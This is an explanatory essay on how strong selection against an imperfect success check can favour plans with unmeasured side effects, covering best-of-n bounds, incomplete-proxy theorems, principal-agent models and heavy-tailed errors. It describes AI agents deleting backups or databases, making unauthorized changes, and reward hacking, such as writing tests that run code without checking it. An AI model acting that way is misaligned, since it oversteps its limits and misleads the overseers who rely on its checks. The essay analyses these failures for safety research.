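# How strong selection on checked success can favour plans with unmeasured side effects

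## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Developers often improve AI systems by selection. They let a system make many attempts at a task, test which attempts succeeded, and keep or reinforce those. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that the test misses things people care about, and that strong selection then favours attempts that succeed at the expense of those things.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that can run commands and change settings by itself, to cut the cost of its servers. The company judges the result by the monthly bill and the share of the time that its website stays up. One plan shuts down idle machines, which lowers the bill from $40,000 to $31,000. A second plan does this and also deletes the database backups, which saves a further $3,000. The website doesn't need the backups to run, so it stays up as before and the second plan wins. Nobody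 at the company tests the backups by restoring one, so the company doesn't find out they are gone until the database fails and it needs them.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a partial parallel from February 2026. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Alexey Grigorev added a new website to the setup that already ran his course platform, although his coding agent advised against it. The agent later ran a command that destroyed the platform's database and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev had never fully tested the restore process, but Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later. He noticed the loss almost at once, whereas in the worrying version nobody does. He also chose the saving himself, and no search over plans had favoured the deletion.

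### Terms

A *plan* is a course of action, or an output such as a piece of code, that a system proposes or carries out. The *success check*, such as a test suite, a learned grader or a human reviewer, determines whether a plan achieved its task, and selection depends on its result. In the server case, the check consists of the bill and the uptime figure. These two numbers are a *proxy*, a measured quantity that the agent optimizes in place of the true goal. The true goal is a cheaper service that the company can still rely on. The ability to recover from a crash is an *unmeasured dimension* because the company cares about it but the check does not measure it.

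A *side effect* is an unrequested change that the task's owner would not want, made by a plan that does achieve the task. The deleted backups are a side effect, because the bill did fall. A *false pass* is a plan that the check accepts even though the plan did not achieve the task. For example, the agent might book the servers to another department's account, which would shrink the bill without reducing what the company pays. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the programs that score simulated robot tasks, calls this "phantom success" and includes cases where a robot only passes through the accepted position on its way somewhere else. A *hidden failure* is an accepted plan that is a false pass or has a side effect, where neither the check nor any inspection caught the problem.

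The general idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made "negative side effects" a research problem for AI and distinguished them from *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the true goal, or that damage it. Their imaginary cleaning robot causes a side effect when it knocks over a vase to clean faster, and hacks its reward when it disables its vision so that it finds no mess.

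### Optimization pressure

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimization as choosing an option from a space of options because it scores highly on some function. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process favours high-scoring plans over the plans it would otherwise produce. Developers apply it mainly through best-of-n sampling, planning by search, and reinforcement learning.

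Best-of-n is the simplest selection method. A model writes n answers to the same request, a grader scores them, and the system keeps the top one. The *base distribution* is the set of plans the model would produce without selection, each with its frequency. *KL divergence* measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of plans from this base. If a plan has probability q before selection and p after it, the KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the selected plans, measured in nats.

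For best-of-n the figure depends on n alone, provided that no two plans tie. Replace each plan's score by its rank u in the base distribution, a number between 0 and 1. Unselected plans spread evenly over that range, while the highest of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Under that density ln u averages −1/n, which gives

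KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If a model produces a certain kind of plan once in 10,000 attempts on average, and that kind of plan always outscores the others, best-of-n will select one with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of selecting the one-in-10,000 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |

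If deleting the backups is such a plan, a company will almost never come across it when sampling ten plans, but will usually get it when sampling ten thousand.

The formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though researchers long treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this and showed that the bound is close to the true value while the model is unlikely to repeat itself among the n samples. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one that passes a check and one that fails. However large n becomes, selection can only remove the failures, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats. By the same reasoning, if a fraction f of the base distribution passes a pass/fail check, selecting on that check can move the distribution by at most ln(1/f) nats. This limit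 is very small for an easy task, but it is 9.2 nats for a task that one plan in 10,000 passes. A pass/fail check can therefore still exert heavy selection pressure, but only where success is rare.

Planning by search applies selection pressure when the system acts. The planner predicts the results of many possible action sequences and favours those with the best predicted scores. In the simulated robot experiments of *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), it samples 256 sequences of 20 steps each, scattered around what a policy copied from earlier data would do. It weights each sequence by exp(score/λ), carries out the first step of the weighted average, and then plans again. Lowering the "temperature" λ increases the pressure. At a very high λ all 256 sequences count about equally, and as λ approaches zero the top-scoring sequence gets all the weight, which is best-of-256 selection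 over plans.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by making outputs that earned a high reward more probable. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution, which Beirami and colleagues give in closed form, multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. This is the planner's weighting with β in place of λ. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the same best-of-n bound by a more general route and compares best-of-n, at n = e^Δ, with reinforcement learning limited to a KL divergence of Δ nats. KL divergence thus puts quite different procedures on one scale, but it doesn't capture the fact that the model keeps the preference it acquires through reinforcement learning, while best-of-n doesn't change the model.

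### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The success check registers only some of the dimensions that people care about.
2. The process ranks plans by what the check registers.
3. Some plans score higher *because* of what they cost on a dimension that the check does not register.
4. Inspection removes the plans whose damage is visible.
5. Therefore, as optimization pressure rises, plans with hidden damage make up a growing share of the plans that survive.

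The first premise is the safest, at least as a description of current practice. In the office software benchmark from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), the validators confirm that the requested state exists, but not that the agent left everything else alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the side effects that such a check misses. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks lists the changes that the user authorized. If an agent cancels one meeting as asked but also cancels the rest of the series, the benchmark credits it with meeting the goal and records the extra cancellations as a violation. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorized change. Some of these cases come from deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark sets no real goal and counts any change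 before a clarifying question as a violation. Without those requests the rate is 4.1%, which is the fairer number for side effects of successful plans.

How much a check misses depends partly on the effort put into it. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, the evaluator compares the final state of the records with a reference state in all 507 cases, and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Such a check would catch the cancelled series, but it would catch the missing backups only if somebody had thought to include the backups in the comparison.

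The second premise is true of best-of-n by construction and roughly true of reinforcement learning. It looks weaker for an agent that drafts three plans and carries out the one it rates highest, since best-of-3 applies only 0.4 nats of selection. Defenders of the argument reply that training had already shaped the model that wrote the drafts, and that this pressure counts too. That is a fair reply, but it makes the premise depend on what the training rewarded. A model may also have learned from other data to avoid damage, in which case its ranking of plans doesn't depend on the score alone.

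Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Amodei and colleagues expected an agent to cause major disruption if that brought "even a tiny advantage" for its task. This is right for an agent that cares only about the task, but the disruption has to bring some advantage. Backups cost money, so deleting them lowers the bill. Deleting the company's holiday photographs from a disk that it pays for anyway doesn't lower the bill, so selection on the bill gives no reason to expect it. Where damage and score are unrelated, stronger selection leaves the damage about as common as it was in the base distribution.

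Errors in the score can produce false passes even without such a trade-off. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates are off by about $100. The estimates are right on average, but an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. The entry argues that a more powerful optimizer, which searches more options, will find more such errors. It concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens. It also notes that if the goal and the proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal.

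*Task Success Is Not Enough* does not establish the third premise either. Two of its models met the goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and 7.5%. If success on these tasks required damage, the gap should not be so wide. Much of the damage came from models that guessed which email the user meant when they should have asked, which looks more like carelessness than a way to succeed more often.

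The fourth premise is that some of the damage is hidden. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones "that are harder to detect". It also argues that people cannot trace all the consequences of a very capable system's output, so some damage will always escape them. It is unclear what proportion would escape. Hidden damage might fall along with visible damage if inspectors caught most damage and their corrections taught the system to avoid damage in general, but not if they only removed what they happened to notice.

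Even then, the conclusion is about the share of remaining failures that are hidden. Removing visible failures raises that share without adding any hidden ones. For hidden side effects to become more *frequent* under selection pressure, the third premise must hold for them, meaning that the unseen damage also helps a plan succeed on the check.

### When the check covers everything

The argument fails without the first premise, and that premise comes close to failing for computer-checked proofs. Such a proof is written in a formal language, and a small program tests every step against the rules of logic. If the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician wanted, a proof that passes establishes it, however long or ugly the proof is and whether it was the first attempt or the best of ten thousand. More selection just makes it possible to prove harder theorems. The remaining danger is that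 someone may have formalized a different, easier claim, since strong search is good at finding claims that are easy to prove.

Bakshi and Bose tested the contrast by giving their planner either a scorer learned from human preferences or the true reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they lowered λ from 3 to 0.01. The true return fell from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but rose from 884 to 980 with the true reward. In the worst of their settings, harder search against a learned scorer cut the true return by 76%, even though the scorers agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out human or synthetic judgements. These results are evidence that selection pressure makes an incomplete proxy fail, but not yet that it produces hidden failures, because a robot that stumbles or leaves a drawer shut fails visibly.

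On Hopper, a one-legged robot, harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward. In most of the hard-search runs, the robot fell before the episode ended. The planner added up the reward over only the next 20 steps, so its score did not reflect a fall that came later.

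## Why would improving what is checked use up what is not?

Deleting the backups lowers the server bill because backups cost money. The resource argument generalizes this case. Most things that people value take money, time, space or attention, and all of these are limited. Once a system has made all the improvements that need no extra resources, it can raise the measured qualities further only by taking resources from the unmeasured ones. If this is right, the third premise does not require damage and high scores to coincide by chance.

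### Trading away what the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns the argument into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person values. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and no attribute can fall below a set floor. The total is limited, because a state is feasible only if a cost function, which also rises with every attribute, is at or below zero. The person cannot describe all L attributes to a machine, so the machine gets a proxy that depends on only J of them. The machine then changes the world step by step, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model makes no other assumption about the route.

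By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its floor. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its floor at the end. The machine could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. Only the gain affects the proxy, so the new state would score higher, and the process could not have ended at the first one. This holds however small the gain is, so a machine that fully maximizes the proxy will give up any amount of an omitted attribute for the smallest improvement in a measured one.

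Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

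Let every floor be 0, and let the site start at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue but a varied feed and a healthy community. The squares already add up to 100, so there is no room to spare. If the machine raises A and B together and lowers C and D together, it passes through these states:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
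| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true utility rise together up to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state, so anyone who checked the proxy against the goal during this phase would find that it worked. But diversity falls by more and more for each gain in revenue. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the loss equals the gain, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) it is seven times as large. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the true utility by 1.86. In their own run of this example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case the utility generated eventually turned negative.

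### When does the trade become harmful?

Theorem 1 is compatible with a final state that is better than the starting one. If the site had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12, the same optimization would have raised its utility to 14.1. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). The example there has two attributes, x and y, with floors at 0, a true utility of x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and x alone as the proxy. Optimization ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, where the floor limits the damage. Someone who started at (3, 3) loses utility, but someone who started at (2, 2) gains a little.

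Theorem 2 removes that protection. It gives the exact condition, compactness, under which *any* incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every level of utility, the set of states that reach that level and satisfy the constraint, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. This means that moving the world far enough in any one direction must eventually lead to states that are either impossible or worse than that level.

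In the proof that compactness leads to harm, a state is acceptable if its utility is at least the chosen level. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor is low enough, the machine can lower an omitted attribute and raise a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy score than every acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. A machine that keeps approaching the highest possible score must therefore eventually leave the acceptable states. In Neth's example, moving the floor under y from 0 to −10 raises the best attainable proxy score only from 4.25 to 4.32, while the true utility at that point drops from 4.25 to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, it drops to about −95.7.

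In another of Neth's examples, compactness fails but no harm results. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the machine gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the true utility keeps rising however far the trade goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns rule out such cases. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the room it takes up under the constraint. Compactness holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and raising an attribute never comes to take up almost no room. Falling sensitivity fits many things that people want only in limited amounts.

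Neth finds compactness too strong as well as too weak. It excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition on the starting point, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. Optimizing the proxy must then leave utility below its starting value. In the recommender example, no feasible state without diversity has a utility above 17.3, so Actual Balance holds for a site that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5). It fails for a site that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16, yet that site also ends up worse off, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for harm.

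All of these results describe where complete optimization ends, but they give no rate, so a developer cannot use them to judge whether sampling ten plans or ten million is too many. Rohin Shah praised the paper in his research digest, the Alignment Newsletter, as a formalization of several important ideas. But in the same issue and the discussion below it, he doubted that AI systems will by default behave as maximizers of a fixed utility function.

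### Teachers, builders and AI agents

Economists studied the same problem in employees long before it was studied in machines. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills that the tests covered.

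In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays according to noisy measures of some of them. If all effort comes from one limited supply, the worker shifts it between tasks until the last hour spent on each brings the same reward. A bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from tasks whose results can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They prove that the best contract then has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk, because any bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline.

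The fixed wage works because the model assumes that people do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide it as the employer asks. Whether an AI system has anything similar depends on what it learned apart from the score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent this in the multitask model with a number λ between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation rather than the developer's real goals drives the agent's behaviour. If a quality is worth w to the developer and earns a reward r in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if it were worth λr + (1 − λ)w. A quality outside the evaluation earns no reward, so it counts for only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts less effort into the unevaluated qualities than the developer would want, or at best the same amount.

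The size of the shortfall depends heavily on λ. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable and effort e produces √e of either one. The evaluation rewards the first at its true worth and ignores the second. The ideal split of effort is 50/50, but the agent puts 80% into the evaluated quality at λ = 0.5 and 99% at λ = 0.9. So if the agent has some other reason to preserve the omitted quality, that quality need not fall to its floor as it does in Theorem 1. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

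Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the qualities with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. However, this count treats all qualities as equally important, and a developer would presumably check the important ones first. Their conclusion that reward hacking becomes ever more severe also requires distortion to grow as coverage shrinks, but their main theorem proves only that some distortion exists wherever coverage is incomplete.

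### Must the attributes compete?

The resource argument depends on competition between attributes, and Holmstrom and Milgrom treat that as an open question for each pair of tasks. Suppose an employer can measure the teaching of basic skills but not of reasoning. The best bonus for basic skills is then proportional to

v₁ − v₂ · (c₁₂ / c₂₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning. The term c₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and c₂₂ is the rate at which effort on reasoning becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete, c₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly to nothing. If work on one makes the other easier, c₁₂ is negative. The bonus should then be *larger* than if reasoning did not matter, since it improves both.

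Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude the second case by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up room under the constraint. Real attributes often behave differently. An agent that repairs a memory leak lowers the server bill and makes crashes rarer. An attribute may also take no resources to maintain, like the company's holiday photographs. Lowering such an attribute frees no resources for others, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails at that step.

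A defender of the argument can answer that harmless improvements run out. A badly run server offers many ways to save money without harming anything, and a mild search will find some of them. Once they are gone, any further saving requires giving something up. This would explain why moderate optimization so often helps and why only strong optimization does harm. The answer is reasonable where the measured quality has a limit that optimization can approach. But it doesn't establish that further gains would sacrifice everything else people care about, and a developer would have to check each attribute separately.

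### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. If the machine may not change C or D, every gain in A + B is a gain in true utility, and overoptimization disappears. But the machine can then no longer reduce C or D to increase A or B, even when doing so would raise true utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7) it could not increase A + B, because that would require C or D to shrink. From (1, 1, 6, 6), which leaves some room unused, it could reach about (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) and raise the utility from 14 to 19.5. The remedy also requires the machine to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this with general penalties on changing the world, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult.

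The second remedy is to give the machine a new proxy at regular intervals, or to switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing. A machine that optimizes only the proxy might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the person can react, so the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. The paper therefore adds the assumption that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it changes things no more than its gain in the proxy requires. The person can then build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, so that near the current state any rise in the proxy will raise true utility.

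In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At (1, 1, 7, 7), this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement but 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the four sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the machine. The person must therefore know the sensitivities at every stage and intervene before the machine has moved too far, and the machine must let the person change its goal.

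Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. The proxy then contains only the attribute with the highest sensitivity and the one with the lowest, and everything else stays fixed. On the recommender site, the machine could first trade diversity for revenue, moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trade well-being for engagement, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5).

Neth objects that the combined remedy assumes away the original difficulty. It requires a measure of whichever attributes are being traded off, including community well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure. Working out the sensitivities also requires knowing the true utility. Someone who had all this would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better one. This more modest rule requires only a sense of whether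 things are improving, but he concedes that even this is hard to get when the effects arrive late or have several possible causes. The rule gives the least protection against hidden damage, such as the deleted backups.

### Proxies that cover everything badly

Neth also questions the assumption that proxies omit attributes. A proxy might cover everything that matters but weight it crudely, for example by adding up scores that should have different weights. Or it might measure something that only correlates with the goal. A person rating an AI model's answers probably has some sense of their accuracy, tone and usefulness, even if the rating gives tone too much weight. Neth still thinks proxies that omit attributes are worth studying, because some things are too hard to measure, but he considers the restriction to such proxies a limitation of the model.

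Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can do serious harm even if it includes every attribute that people value. They define a *tradeoff proxy* as one that rises with each of these attributes, as true utility does, but may trade them off at different rates than true utility. Optimizing it leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that, if the possible levels of the attributes are bounded, optimizing some tradeoff proxy will bring human value down to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state that people value that little. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The frontier includes a state with as many meals as possible and no satisfaction,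 and optimizing some proxy that rises with both will lead there.

The recommender site shows how much the weights matter. Under its constraint, maximizing a weighted sum of the four attributes leads to levels proportional to the weights:

| Weights on A, B, C, D | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | (7.6, 3.8, 3.8, 3.8) | 18.9 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
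| 10, 1, 1, 1 | (9.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0) | 12.8 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | (10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10.3 |

A proxy that counts revenue ten times too heavily does more harm here than one that leaves out diversity and well-being, so Cross and colleagues are right that including everything that matters doesn't guarantee a good outcome. But a proxy that counts revenue twice as heavily as it should loses only about 5% of the attainable utility, however hard the machine optimizes it. This supports Neth's point, since a crude measure of everything may be good enough if its weights are roughly right.

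Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy must be if its errors can take any form. In their finite model, the world has a fixed number of possible states, each with a human value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the machine's values differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose that people do not value all states equally and consider none of them perfect. Then a catastrophic proxy, one that drives human value to its minimum under unlimited optimization, can pass this test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Any smaller β would allow no errors. The proof constructs such a proxy by taking the true values and giving the worst state the highest score.

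They illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. There are four states, so the threshold is 1/4:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The harm grows with optimization pressure. Suppose that all four states are equally likely at first, and that the agent reweights each by exp(k × value), the rule that Bakshi and Bose's planner applied with k = 1/λ. At k = 0, the chance of a crash is 25% and the average human value is 0.50. These become 53% and 0.38 at k = 5, and 88% and 0.11 at k = 20. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and a test that left the proxy wrong on even one of them could miss the crash. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must contain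 more errors, because it must also mark down every perfect state. In a world that varies continuously, no such test is enough, however strict, because a proxy can agree with human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst point.

These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The agent at the junction is wrong about only one state, but it is the worst state and the error is as large as possible. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with the spike unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. A tradeoff proxy leads to the worst feasible state only if the set of possibilities is oddly shaped. Calculating the probability of a harmful proxy would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of values. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions,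 which might provide a starting point, but Cross and colleagues note that each function's probability would then depend on how simplicity is measured. They still take the results as a reason to limit optimization pressure, for instance with quantilizers, and not to rely only on tests before deployment.

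## When does a good measure fail at high scores?

Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy can agree with human values almost everywhere and still be badly wrong at one point, but they did not show how likely this is. The statistics of measurement error give a partial answer. If a score is the sum of a plan's true value and an error, the effect of strong selection depends on how common very large errors are and which plans have them.

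### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a company chooses between programs by counting the errors each one logs in a week, because reliable programs usually log fewer. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways such a measure can fail, using a scheme Garrabrant had proposed earlier.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score | The program with the fewest logged errors is good, but it also had a quiet week |
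| Extremal | At extreme scores, the measure and the goal are no longer related as they are in ordinary cases | A program that logs no errors at all has stopped running |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure in a way that does not change the goal | An engineer turns off error logging |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A supplier who knows how the company chooses makes its program log errors as "notices" |

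In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, every possible state of the world has a true value G and a measured value M, and the person in charge permits only states where M is at least a threshold c. Regressional failure requires only random noise in M. States that pass a high threshold are then worth less than their scores suggest, but on average they are still better than states chosen without a threshold. Extremal failure is more serious because a high threshold may leave only states unlike those in which anyone observed how M relates to G, and these can be worse than the average unselected state.

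Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why a good measure can fail at high scores. One is "model insufficiency", where the measure rests on an approximation that works only in the ordinary range. A straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well, but selection favours cases far beyond that stretch, where the curve has bent away from the line. The other is a "change in regime", where the relationship between the measure and the goal changes beyond some point. Wind speed, for example, depends on height in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it. In their simplest formula, where M is the measure and G is the true value, G = M + x as long as M is at most a, and G = M + y beyond that. If y is far below x, G drops sharply when M passes a, and data from below a don't show this drop.

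In AI agents, extremal and causal failure are often hard to tell apart. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example of extremal failure in which an agent that has to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, writes tests that run the lines without checking the logic. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this failure is at least partly causal, because the agent produced the high coverage itself rather than selecting an existing program that had it.

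A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows extremal failure without any such intervention. A model gives one of three answers to a request:

| Answer | Frequency | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but appealing to the grader | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Without selection, score and quality correlate at 0.88, so the grader looks excellent. Best-of-n raises the average quality from 0.74 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 5, because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. The average falls back to 0.73 by n = 20 and to 0.47 at n = 100, because the sample then usually contains a bad answer, which is always selected.

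In Garrabrant's own example, each point on a plane has a score U and a value V. The two are normally distributed and correlated, but no point can lie outside a large circle around the centre. Someone samples points and keeps the one with the highest U. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5, in standard deviations. At first, more samples bring a higher U and also a higher V, which is on average 0.8 times U. This trend meets the circle at about U = 3.9 and V = 3.1, and reaching that score takes tens of thousands of samples. Higher scores exist only in the narrowing strip near the circle's edge, where V can be at most 2.2 at U = 4.5 and must be 0 at U = 5. In that strip, the limit on which points are possible determines the choice, and the correlation no longer matters. The circle works like the limited screen space on the recommender site, where the last gains in revenue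 require the largest losses in everything else.

Getting close to U = 5 would take more than a trillion samples, so the correlation would still hold in a check of the first thousand. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that the four kinds of failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Weak optimization stays in the ordinary range, where extremal failure does not occur. Adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over, and a system's own search finds adversarial strategies only once it is powerful enough. Demski and Garrabrant present this order as a rough tendency, and the level at which a given failure appears can differ enormously between cases. Extremal failure sets in after a handful of samples in the three-answer example, but only after tens of thousands in the circle example.

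### Light and heavy tails

Suppose that a plan's score is its value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan's expected value is then half its score, however high the score. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8, while the highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. In this purely regressional failure, the plan with the highest score is still the best choice, as Arbital noted, but anyone who takes the scores at face value will be more disappointed the more plans they choose from.

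The normal distribution has a light tail, which means that extreme values are at least exponentially rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this standard definition, which requires eᵗˣ · P(X > x) to grow without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

Suppose half of all plans have value 1 and half have value 0, and a company accepts every plan whose score reaches a pass mark. The table gives the share of accepted plans that have value 1, for a standard normal error, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³.

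| Pass mark | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

At a pass mark of 5, a good plan needs an error of at least 4 to pass, and a worthless plan needs an error of at least 5. Normal errors reach 4 about 110 times as often as they reach 5, so nearly all accepted plans are good. Power-law errors reach 4 only 1.7 times as often as 5, and they reach 99 only 1.03 times as often as 100. So when errors follow a power law and the pass mark is very high, every accepted plan needs an enormous error, and a slightly better plan has almost no advantage.

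The same comparison explains why a single huge error becomes the most likely source of a high score. A score of 8 could be a value of 4 plus an error of 4, or a value of 0 plus an error of 8. If both quantities are standard normal, the even split is about nine million times as likely, because the probability falls faster and faster with distance from the mean. If both follow the power law from the table, the uneven split is about 60 times as likely, because two fairly rare events together are much less likely than one very rare event. That event could be an extreme value or an extreme error, but it will almost always be an extreme error if the value has a much lighter tail than the error.

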